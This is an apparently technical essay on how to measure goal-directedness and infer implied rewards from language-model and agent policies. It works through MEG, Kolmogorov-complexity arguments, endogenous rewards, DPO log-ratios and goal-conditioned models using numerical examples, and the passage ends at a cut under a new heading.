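MacDermott and colleagues write that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well by accident. In their results, the score falls up to three goal squares but rises again at four. The score for the best reward found stays high. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than a reward for the whole region.

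With one goal square, the best reward the search found scores slightly lower than the environment's own reward, although that reward also depends only on squares. The search can stop before it reaches the best reward, so its result is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

### Why a reward on states restricts nothing in text

In CliffWorld, many routes lead to the same square, and a reward on squares can't distinguish between them. In text generation, the state already includes the last token. A reward for arriving at the text "the dog" is therefore the same thing as a reward for writing "dog" after "the". We can copy any reward on actions into a reward on states:

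R(text followed by token a) = r(text, a).

The two-letter strings have six letter choices, and each choice leads to a different text: A, B, AA, AB, BA or BB. If the generator writes A 90% of the time after a B, we give the state BA a reward of log 0.9 and the state BB a reward of log 0.1. Doing the same for the other four texts gives the log-probability reward again, and it now depends only on states.

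This makes MEG easy to compute for text. Some allowed reward predicts the policy exactly, so the average log-probability in step 3 is minus the policy's entropy. For texts of fixed length, the score is then

(number of tokens) × log(vocabulary size) − (entropy of the text).

The two-letter generator that begins with A 80% of the time has an entropy of 1.12, so it scores 1.39 − 1.12 = 0.27. The score measures how predictable the output is, so a broken program can score higher than a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program that writes "the" forever gets the maximum of 10.8 nats per token, while a chatbot with an average entropy of 2 nats per token would get 8.8.

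MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that measuring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little, because every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions. They also prove that if decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the policy scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. A chatbot affects its reader only through the conversation, so it scores at least as high for the text of the conversation as for its effect on the reader.

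As with rewards given only at the end, the limit makes a difference only if some different texts count as the same outcome. A generator that always writes AB scores 1.39 if the reward can depend on the whole string. If the reward can depend only on the number of As, the best prediction splits its probability equally between AB and BA, so the score falls to 0.69.

For a model that writes computer programs, a natural outcome to use is whether the program passes a set of tests. Suppose one in a million random texts of a given length would pass. A model whose programs always pass then scores log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. This is strong evidence that the model isn't typing at random, but that is an easy hypothesis to reject. Software that prints one stored solution whatever the task would also score 13.8, as long as that solution passes. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the tests,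 as we exchanged the documents behind the two commands. MacDermott and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, and note that their score describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it.

### Short descriptions of rewards

We could also exclude the log-probability reward for being too complicated. For example, an agent on a grid of 100 squares with four moves in each has a policy with three independent probabilities per square. If we store each probability in 10 bits, the policy takes 3,000 bits. The log-probability reward takes just as many, as it did for the word-pair table. But if the agent is soft-optimal for reaching one particular square, we can specify its reward by naming that square.

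| Description | 100 squares | 1,000,000 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Table of the policy's probabilities | 3,000 bits | 30 million bits |
| Log-probability reward | 3,000 bits | 30 million bits |
| Name of the goal square | 7 bits | 20 bits |

We also need a map of the grid and a planner, meaning a program that solves the soft equations, to recover the policy from the goal square. The planner is the same length for both grids. An empty grid is easy to describe, but a maze may take one bit for each place where a wall could stand, which is 180 bits for the smaller grid.

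The saving looks like evidence that the agent really has this goal. However, we are comparing a clever description of the reward with a clumsy description of the policy. The usual way to avoid this is to use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Let r be the log-probability reward of a policy π. One short extra instruction turns a program for either of them into a program for the other. So for some constant c that doesn't depend on the policy,

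K(r) ≤ K(π) + c and K(π) ≤ K(r) + c.

The two complexities differ by at most a line or two of code (with the numbers computed to whatever precision we ask for).

Now let r be any reward that rationalises π, however cleverly chosen. If we have the environment M and a program for r, we can run the planner and get π. Therefore

K(π | M) ≤ K(r | M) + c,

where K(· | M) is the length of the shortest program that can consult M for free, and c is now the length of the planner. If the planner is free as well, c shrinks to almost nothing. No rationalising reward can then be much simpler than the policy.

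The grid agent's policy also has a shorter description than the 3,000-bit table, namely "plan a route to square 37". The reward contributes only the words "square 37" to that description.

Conversely, any simple policy has a simple reward that rationalises it, namely its log-probability reward. If a robot goes north 97% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other directions at random, its policy has a very short description, and therefore so does its reward. So if the only test is whether a simple reward exists, this robot passes, as does the route planner.

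The comparison becomes informative if we restrict the ways of describing a policy. We could allow only tables, or only rules that react to what is directly in front of the agent, or we could limit the computing time. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible game to the end, but the search would never finish. To play strongly within a few seconds, a program needs something else, such as a large network of stored weights. With a time limit, "win at chess" can therefore be far shorter than any usable description of the policy.

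### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes such a comparison using Bayes' rule. A *device* here is a system that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function and mostly takes the actions that are best according to that function. The authors give each possibility a 50% prior probability, then update on what the system does.

Orseau and colleagues test a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device may react only to its last move and to whatever is in the next cell in that direction. There are 24 combinations of these, and specifying a fixed reaction to each takes 48 bits. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, and specifying which one takes 2 bits. Both kinds of system may sometimes deviate from their rule. Orseau and colleagues average over all devices and over all agents, which penalizes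 flexibility because the average over devices spreads probability across many more possible behaviours.

The table gives the negative log-probability of several paths under each description. The description with the lower number fits the path better, and a difference of d multiplies the odds in its favor by eᵈ.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
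| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The detour to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence for an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The random path is hard to predict whether it comes from an agent or a device, and it leaves a 92% chance of a device.

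On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If we model the triangle as a device, this path scores 64.5, where lower is better. An agent with a fixed goal scores 92.1, and an agent that may occasionally switch goals scores 30.3. So whether the path looks like the work of a device or an agent depends on which agents we allow.

The log-probability reward isn't among the four goals, so it can't make everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing any computable program as a device. Some of these programs plan, so describing an agent as a device needs at most a fixed number of extra bits. They suggest favouring fast programs, which penalises devices that plan. But agents still aren't penalised for planning, so too many systems may now look like agents. To compensate, they suggest lowering the prior probability of a utility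 function with a description of ℓ bits, for example from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This seems arbitrary to me. It may give sensible answers, but the system's behaviour gives no reason to double the penalty instead of tripling it.

They acknowledge this dependence on the observer, saying that the result is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. It isn't meant to reveal how the system works inside. One of their examples is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network by listing its weights takes far longer than saying "it wants to win at Go."

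### Counting the rewards that fit

Instead of looking for one simple reward, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider how many rewards make a policy optimal. They work mainly with deterministic policies and ordinary optimality. Their score compares two ways of drawing a policy at random: drawing a reward and then taking an optimal policy for it, or drawing the policy directly. The score is

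G(π) = P(π | draw a reward and optimise) / P(π | draw a policy).

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, but we would almost never draw one at random.

Suppose a person in one of two rooms either stays or crosses to the other at each step. Each of the four possible moves gets a random reward between −1 and 1, and future rewards count almost as much as present ones. Always staying in the starting room is almost never optimal, because staying in one room nearly always gives a higher reward than staying in the other, and a patient person would cross once to get it. Crossing at every step is optimal for 29% of rewards, settling in the first room for 35%, and settling in the second for 35%. Drawing the policy directly, instead of the reward, gives each of these four policies a probability of 25%. The scores are therefore about 0 for always staying, 1.17 for always crossing and 1.42 for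 settling in a particular room.

In larger processes nobody can count all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which way a policy was drawn. If both ways are equally common and the classifier gives probability p to the first, the score is p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 random processes with 10 states and 4 actions, in which every state had an action that led back to that state. The most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck in such a loop. Optimal policies got stuck less often and tended to visit states with more exits.

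They also tried, with less success, to favour simple rewards by drawing *sparse* ones, which are zero for most transitions. Their classifiers could not reliably tell policies optimal for sparse rewards from policies optimal for dense ones. In processes with completely random transitions, nearly all policies were optimal about equally often, whether or not the rewards were sparse, so the score was about 1 and provided no evidence either way.

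For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training losses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on math problems, computing the loss on every token, on ten tokens per text or on one. Using the models' internal activations, a classifier could identify which loss had been used, even on a second set of problems. However, all three losses train the model to predict the next token of a given text. The classifier detected how sparse the training signal was, and inferring goals from that would require a further argument.

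Their appendix also describes a measure by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy that uses Kolmogorov complexity. For a given utility function, it takes the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the observed one, and subtracts the complexity of the utility function together with its model of the world. The score is the largest such difference over all utility functions. But if a short planning program can produce a policy that does as well, the difference can't exceed the length of that program, which is the same bound as before. The bound doesn't apply to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, which gets an infinite score.

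### When the planner is unknown too

So far, we have assumed that we know how the system turns a reward into choices. But people don't always choose in a soft-optimal way, because they forget things, misjudge probabilities and put off unpleasant tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore assume that the planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, is unknown. They allow any such function, so an observer who knows a person's whole policy has to split it into a planner and a reward.

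Their first result is that, without further assumptions, a policy does not rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner turns it into that policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy.

Their second result is that preferring simple pairs of planner and reward doesn't solve the problem. Three degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest possible:

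- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

The argument is like the one for the log-probability reward. We can compute the policy from any pair that produces it, then build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions. So no degenerate pair can be much longer than the shortest pair that produces the policy. The greedy pair is a deterministic version of the log-probability reward.

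Favoring simple explanations also doesn't help distinguish a reward from its negative. If a planner produces the policy from a reward, then a planner that first negates the reward it is given produces the same policy from the negative reward, and describing this second pair takes only a couple of extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her rewards in the two cases are opposites, but she is rational in both.

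These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what a person values, but they matter less for deciding whether a system is goal-directed. An agent that minimises a reward is as goal-directed as one that maximises its negative, which is why MEG gives both the same score. If a mouse follows the cheese whenever we move it, the mouse's choices depend on their effects, whether we attribute this to the reward or entirely to the planner.

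The degenerate pairs are only close to the simplest, and the small gap can matter. Suppose the grid agent's planner takes 2,000 bits and its goal takes 7. The degenerate description "ignore the reward and do what this planner would do for square 37" takes the same 2,007 bits plus the words for ignoring the reward, so the sensible pair is slightly shorter. If we halve the probability of a pair for each extra bit, a 10-bit advantage favours the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. But such a small difference depends on the programming language, and another language could reverse it.

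Armstrong and Mindermann believe that for humans the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all our biases and how strong each one is. They give reasons, such as the variation between cultures in what people consider rational, but present it as a conjecture. For a program that contains a short planner and a short goal, the conjecture seems unlikely to hold.

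Limits on computing time don't remove the degenerate pairs, because a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we can use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or approximately rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. Soft optimality with a fixed λ is one such assumption, and it rules out planners that ignore or reverse the reward. But the log-probability reward still fits, so we need to limit the rewards as well.

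### Measures for language models

In most recent tests of language models, the experimenter names a goal, gives the model a task and checks how well the model pursues that goal. Nobody computes a reward from the model's behaviour, so the log-probability reward can't be chosen.

A model can fail such a test because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's abilities separately, then tests how fully the model uses them in a larger task that requires several at once. For example, suppose a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time when tested separately, and errors in the two steps are independent. It should then complete both 81% of the time. If it completes both only 60% of the time, it is not fully using its abilities. The evaluation covered four tasks and models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI,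 and most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a language model agent in grid worlds and compares its moves with an optimal policy for the stated goal. The agent's performance held up when the researchers changed the grids without changing the task's difficulty, which is some evidence against a memorised route. The agent also coped with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But its performance varied with the difficulty of the task, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The effect of these objects counts against a reward that depends only on reaching the stated goal, unless we treat the distraction as a planning mistake.

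Both evaluations limit the reward to success at a task the experimenter chose. A high score is evidence that the model pursues this goal in this setting, but a low score does not rule out that it pursues some other goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, partly because behaviour often fits several versions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They add that the usual models describe a single agent in a passive environment, and that the calculations quickly become intractable when other agents respond to it, as people do in conversation.

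CliffWorld shows that the problem of versions is real. The agent with four goal squares was optimal for all four, but a reward for the nearest squares predicted its behavior much better, scoring 35.4 against 18.9. Someone who saw only its route would name the narrower goal. We could test whether that is right by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others. That experiment would settle the question in this case, so I think Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is too strong. Two people who agree on the outcomes, the reward and the model of mistakes will compute the same score from the same policy, though they may still disagree about which rewards were worth testing.

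## What the training history adds to the implied reward

So far we have worked only from a policy and chosen by hand which rewards to allow. We usually know more about a language model, because its developers chose the training text, the loss and often a reward, and may have recorded all three. With that record, we may find that the implied reward estimates something specific, which the theorem alone does not guarantee.

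### What next-token training adds

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each token, the cross-entropy loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write p(a|s) for how often token a follows the text s in the source of the training data. The average loss in state s is then

−Σₐ p(a|s) log π(a|s) = H(p(·|s)) + KL(p(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

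The model can't change the entropy of the data, so the loss is lowest when π equals p. At λ = 1, the log-probability reward of a well-trained model is therefore an estimate of log p(a|s), the log-probability of the data. In an untrained network, the same formula reflects only the random weights, so training adds information about the data to the reward.

That content is about which texts people write. Suppose that two-thirds of the writers who name the hottest planet pick Mercury, and one-third pick Venus, which is correct. The implied rewards are −0.41 for "Mercury" and −1.10 for "Venus", so the common mistake gets a higher reward than the right answer. The reward needn't match any writer's aims either. If half the reviewers of a restaurant praise it and half criticise it, praise and criticism get the same reward, even though no reviewer was indifferent.

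The estimate is also good only where there is data. The loss weights each state by how often it occurs in the training text, so states that never occur there don't affect the loss. The implied rewards in those states depend on how the network generalises from the training text.

### The total reward of a finished response

Without discounting, every reward that rationalises a text generator is λ log π(a|s) plus v(s) − v(s′). Over a whole response the values in between cancel, as potentials do, and v is zero after the last token. Only the first one survives:

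Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) = λ log π(response | prompt) + v(prompt).

A response's total reward is λ times its log-probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the more likely response always has the higher total. The choice of v makes no difference. For example, all three rewards we worked out for the two-step generator give AA a total of −0.916 and BA a total of −1.715. The same holds if we take the logits as Q-values, whatever their offsets.

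The implied reward ranks finished responses by their likelihood, so it tends to favor shorter ones. If tokens have an average log-probability of −2, a 10-token response totals −20 and a 100-token response totals −200, regardless of quality.

### Is there a reward model in every language model?

A *reward model* is normally a separate network that developers train on human judgements to score responses. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that developers don't need to build one, because a good one is "already latently present within any [large language model] trained via standard next-token prediction".

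Li and colleagues start from inverse soft Q-learning, an existing method for inferring a reward from expert behaviour. It searches for the Q-function whose softmax makes the experts' choices most probable, just as next-token training searches for the logits whose softmax makes the training text most probable. If the experts wrote the training text, these are the same problem, so the trained logits solve it. Li and colleagues then read the logits as Q-values and call the implied reward the *endogenous reward*.

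To show that this reward is good, Li and colleagues assume that the experts' policy is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. But any full-support policy satisfies this assumption, including that of careless writers. In the proof, the difference in true reward between two responses is λ times the difference in their log-probabilities under the experts' policy, so the better response is by definition the one the experts were more likely to write. If we want "better" to mean more accurate or more helpful, we have to assume separately that people write such responses more often. That may be reasonable for carefully chosen answers, but it fails in the hottest-planet example.

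The first theorem bounds the error when we use the endogenous reward to predict which of two responses has the higher true reward. The predicted probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most λHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any of the model's log-probabilities. This means that a model close to the experts' policy gives whole responses likelihoods similar to those the experts' policy gives them. The bound is loose. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it reaches 1 at 200 tokens, where it gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

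### What the benchmark results can separate

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses and random guessing scores 50%. They compared the endogenous reward with trained reward models and with methods that prompt the same Qwen model to judge the responses.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
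|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork reward model (trained) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron reward model (trained) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Asking Qwen whether a response is good | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

The endogenous reward averages 70.2% without any extra training, which is a good result, though its 0.1-point lead over the best trained model is effectively a tie. On the hard pairs, however, the endogenous reward does no better than guessing, and asking Qwen for a yes or no works best.

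None of the baselines is the plain likelihood of the response. The undiscounted endogenous reward gives the same ranking as likelihood, so we would need that baseline to find out whether the reward adds anything. Qwen's developers had also already trained this model with preference data and reinforcement learning. Its likelihoods may therefore reflect human judgements that next-token training alone would not have supplied.

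The score that Li and colleagues actually tested isn't quite the undiscounted total. They weight each token's reward, starting from 1 and multiplying by 0.93 at each step until the weight reaches a floor of 0.03. In a response of 500 tokens, the first 49 carry about half of the total weight. The values v no longer cancel with these weights, because each v is added with one weight and subtracted with another. For λ = 1 and weights wₜ, the score is

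Σₜ wₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + w₁v(s₁) − Σₜ₌₂ (wₜ₋₁ − wₜ) v(sₜ).

This score therefore combines likelihood with the arbitrary offset of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit at the second token of one response changes no probability, but it lowers that response's score by 0.7. The offsets of trained networks may still carry useful information. Comparing this score with the same weighted sum of log-probabilities without v could test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison either.

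A second experiment used four system prompts, for academic, business, literary and entertainment writing, and the endogenous reward usually predicted preferences best in the matching domain. On academic pairs, accuracy was 76.9% with the academic prompt but 32.0% with the literary prompt, which means the reward favored the worse response about two times in three. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since users can adjust the reward by instruction. But it weakens the case for treating the endogenous reward as the model's own goal, because a reward that depends this much on the prompt can fit almost anything the model does.

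### Training a model on its own implied reward

Li and colleagues also prove that a model can improve by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. This is possible even though the model is already soft-optimal for that reward, because they drop the entropy bonus. Without it, the best policy always writes the most likely response.

Li and colleagues' second theorem bounds how far the original model and the new policy fall short of the experts in true reward. The bound grows with H²ε for the original model but only with Hε for the new policy. But the true reward measures how likely the experts were to write a response, so a policy that always writes the most likely response does well on it and can even beat the experts. For example, if the two-letter generator is the expert, it earns −1.12 on average under its own log-probability reward, while always writing AA earns −0.92. They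 note that a second round would gain nothing, since the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

In their experiment, this training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8. In mathematics, a model's more likely solutions may well be correct more often, in which case training that makes them even more likely would help. But the reward used a discount factor of 0.95 with no floor, so the first 50 tokens of a solution carried at least 92% of the weight, which makes the reward hard to interpret as a judgement of the solution. Li and colleagues describe these results as initial and warn that the method could amplify a model's existing biases, including false beliefs that fit its training text.

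### Likely text and good text

*LC-ERD* makes a stronger claim about training. It assumes that a model "implicitly satisfies the soft Bellman consistency" during pretraining, and that this makes its logits a latent soft Q-function. Soft Bellman consistency means that Q and V satisfy their two defining equations. Even untrained logits satisfy these equations for the reward they imply.

Yet *LC-ERD* is also frank about what the reward measures. It describes the signal as one of statistical likelihood, not of sound deduction, and sets out to correct it. To do so, it adds potential shaping with

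Φ(s) = V(s) − b KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_c(·|s)),

where b is a positive constant, π is the policy in training, and π_c is a consensus policy made from solutions whose final answer passes a check. When we add this shaping to the endogenous reward, V cancels, leaving

λ log π_base(a|s) + b KL(s) − bγ KL(s′).

Here KL(s) is the divergence in state s. The soft value, which was the reason for treating the logits as Q-values, no longer appears. The remaining terms are the original model's log-probability reward and shaping. Exact shaping can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best. The information about correctness comes from the check on final answers, which *LC-ERD* also uses in a separate loss that pulls the logits towards the consensus.

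The full method raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH benchmark from 46.2% to 65.2%, compared with 53.9% for the endogenous reward of Li and colleagues. Removing the potential lowered the full method's accuracy to 58.4%. These sizeable differences don't support the claim about pretraining, because the final formula works just as well without that claim.

The difference between likely and good outputs is easier to see in writing than in mathematics. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write essays, stories and reports, using the average log-probability of the text as the reward. They found that this pushed the models towards generic, repetitive text, an effect they called *triviality bias*. "Triviality" here means blandness, and is unrelated to the sense in which every full-support policy is trivially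 soft-optimal for some reward.

Their explanation is that the expected reward in any state is a weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities. Without an entropy bonus, putting all the weight on the most likely token maximises this average. An entropy bonus at the matching temperature would prevent this, but it would also leave nothing to learn, because the best policy would be the original one.

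Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the likelihood reward. The reinforcement learning still improved the model's scores on eight of nine writing measures, with other language models as judges. But the reward slightly favoured ordinary sentences over excellent ones. When the researchers asked a panel of language models to mark the excellent sentences in 10,000 texts, those sentences had an average reward of −1.11, compared with −1.08 for the ordinary ones.

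To correct this, they compared the model after fine-tuning on good writing, π_s, with the same model before it, π_b. The new reward is

log π_s(a|s) + k (1 − π_s(a|s))ᶜ log( π_s(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ),

where k and c are positive constants. The last factor is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the middle factor shrinks the correction for tokens that are nearly certain. With this reward, excellent sentences averaged −0.80 and ordinary ones −0.93, and all nine writing scores were higher than with likelihood alone. The correction didn't work by itself, however. Without the log π_s term, the score on one long-form writing benchmark fell to 76.2, below the 83.1 that the model had before any reinforcement learning.

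### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its reference

We can recover more than likelihood when developers fine-tune a model with a reward and a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Suppose that training converges, so that the result π* is soft-optimal. Then

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q is the training reward plus the discounted soft value of what follows. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

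λ log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The left-hand side is the log-ratio reward, and the right-hand side is the training reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential. For text with no discounting, the shaping terms cancel as before except for V(prompt), so the log-ratio of a whole response is its training reward minus V(prompt).

We can check this on the two-letter generator whose reference policy begins with A 90% of the time and is equally likely to pick A or B as the second letter. The training rewards were 2 for BA, 1 for AA and AB, and 0 for BB. With λ = 1, V is 1.05 at the start.

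| String | Before training | After training | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA | 5% | 12.9% | 0.95 | 2 |
| AA | 45% | 42.7% | −0.05 | 1 |
| AB | 45% | 42.7% | −0.05 | 1 |
| BB | 5% | 1.7% | −1.05 | 0 |

The last column exactly matches the training reward. The log-probability reward would have been misleading here, since it gives AA −0.85 and BA −2.05. AA remains more likely only because the reference policy produced it so often, and dividing by the reference policy's probabilities removes that effect.

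The log-ratios for single letters still don't match their training rewards. Writing B first has a log-ratio of 0.38 but a training reward of 0. The difference comes from the shaping term, because B leads to a state where the generator can get a reward of 2.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same identity in the other direction. Earlier methods first trained a reward model on human comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning on its scores. DPO skips both steps and treats λ log(π/π_ref) as the reward from the beginning. The probability that a person prefers response y to response z is then modelled as

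σ( λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) ),

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The unknown V(prompt) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training adjusts π until these probabilities fit the comparisons. If λ is 0.1 and the log-ratio of y is 10 higher than that of z, for example, the predicted probability is 73%. The implied reward of a DPO model does contain information about human preferences, because the developers fitted it to them.

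### Any two models have a log-ratio reward

For any two full-support policies π and π_ref, π is soft-optimal relative to π_ref for the log-ratio reward, whether or not one was trained from the other. When an agent receives this reward and the penalty for leaving π_ref, the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves the same objective as the log-probability reward with the entropy bonus. Even two untrained networks with different random weights have a log-ratio reward, and swapping them reverses its sign.

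A model given further next-token training on cookbooks also has an implied reward, based on the log-ratio of its probabilities to the original model's. This reward favours recipes because the log-ratio estimates how much more common a text is in cookbooks than in the original data, but no reward was used in the training. So when we can infer a training reward from a log-ratio, it is only because we know from the training record that there was such a reward, which model was the reference, and that training came close to the optimum.

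We can't tell from the two models whether training has converged. Suppose developers stop training the two-letter generator when it has learned the second letter but not the first. It still begins with A 90% of the time, but after a B it now writes A 88% of the time. The log-ratios are 0.57 for BA, 0 for AA and AB, and −1.43 for BB. The log-ratio for BA should be 1 higher than for AA, but it is only 0.57 higher. Yet the half-trained generator is exactly soft-optimal for these incorrect rewards, so we can't detect the error from the policies alone.

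The reference can be wrong too. Many developers release only a pretrained model and a final one, although several stages of training lie between them. The log-ratio of these two models combines the effect of the reward with the effects of every other stage. Even with the right reference, we also need λ from the training record; without it, we can recover the rewards only up to scale.

### Actions with uncertain results

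For a model that uses tools, the log-ratios no longer determine the reward of a whole episode. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents whose environment adds text, such as search results or a customer's reply. When that text is random, V(s′) can differ from its average, so the values no longer cancel along an episode.

For example, suppose an agent runs a search that succeeds half the time. It gets a reward of 2 if the search succeeds and 0 if it fails, and makes no further choices. The log-ratio for the search is the same in both cases, since the agent took the same action with the same probability, but the training rewards differ by 2. The log-ratio therefore leaves out luck, and we can't work out from the policies alone how much luck there was.

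But the identity λ log(π*/π_ref) = Q − V still holds for each action. In reinforcement learning, Q − V is the *advantage* of an action, and Oh and colleagues call this version the *progress advantage*. They describe it as a comparison with the average action, though strictly the comparison is with the soft value. The progress advantage therefore doesn't average to zero under the trained policy. Its average is λ KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is positive unless training changed nothing in that state.

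They used the score to choose among several attempts at a task, to predict whether an attempt would fail, and to find the step where it went wrong. They report that it outperformed both trained reward models and scores based on the model's confidence across five benchmarks and four model families. This study includes the comparison with likelihood, and the training record seems to make a real difference. The choice of reference matters because general differences in style swamp the signal when the reference is too distant, and little signal is left when it is too close.

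The exact result applies only to a policy that is optimal for the penalised objective, but many current methods have no explicit penalty and instead clip each update so that no probability changes too much. Oh and colleagues show that if every probability stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of the reference, the divergence from the reference is at most about ε²/2. This keeps the policy close to the reference but doesn't guarantee that it is the best policy at that distance. Clipping also usually limits the change from the policy before the latest update, so many small steps can add up to a large one.

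### Asking a predictor to reach a goal

Developers can also get purposeful behaviour from a predictor without training it on a reward. They can show a model of chess games a heading that says White won, and let it choose White's moves. This is *goal-conditioning*, and Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

π(a | s, goal) = π(a|s) P(goal | s,a) / P(goal | s).

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) studies a flaw in such policies. P(goal | s,a) is the chance of reaching the goal if play continues as it does in the training data. But the conditioned model will condition its later moves on the goal as well, so it chooses its first move using a wrong prediction of the later ones.

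Suppose White can open safely or sharply, and human players do each half the time. After a safe opening, White has no further choices and wins 60% of games. After a sharp opening, White must choose between a strong move that wins 90% of the time and a weak one that wins 10%. Human players choose the strong move 20% of the time, so they win 26% of their sharp games.

When conditioned on winning, the model opens sharply with probability 0.26/(0.26 + 0.60), or 30%. After a sharp opening, it finds the strong move 69% of the time and so wins 65% of these games. It would do better to open sharply, but it usually plays safe because humans handle sharp positions badly.

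This policy isn't soft-optimal for winning. Let a win earn w and a loss 0. After a sharp opening, the model chooses the strong move over the weak one by odds of 2.25 to 1. The strong move's chance of winning is 0.8 higher, so w would have to be 1.01λ. A soft-optimal player with that reward would open sharply 66% of the time, but the model does so only 30% of the time. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from human play lowers the predicted figure to 40%, which still doesn't match. We could refute the claim that the policy is soft-optimal for winning because we named the reward before looking at the choices.

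If developers then train the model on the games it played while conditioned on winning, and condition the trained model on winning again, its forecast reflects how the model itself plays sharp positions.

| Round | Opens sharply | Finds the strong move | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 68% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% | 72% |
| 10 | 92% | almost 100% | 88% |

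The model first learns to handle sharp positions and then to enter them. Karwowski and Douglas prove that this kind of retraining reduces incoherence and improves the return.

They also show that in a deterministic environment it is equivalent to lowering the temperature. For text, we can see why by looking at whole responses. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by its chance of meeting the goal, so after n rounds the probability is proportional to

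π(response) × P(goal | response)ⁿ.

This is the soft-optimal policy for the reward log P(goal | response) at temperature 1/n, with the original predictor as the reference. Even the first round is soft-optimal in this sense, because a text generator's later choices are the only source of randomness, and conditioning accounts for them correctly. In the chess example, the first round is not soft-optimal because of the luck after White's moves. So knowing that a model has trained on its own actions gives us some reason to expect a named reward to fit, whereas knowing only that it is a predictor does not.

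### Training on an objective and pursuing it

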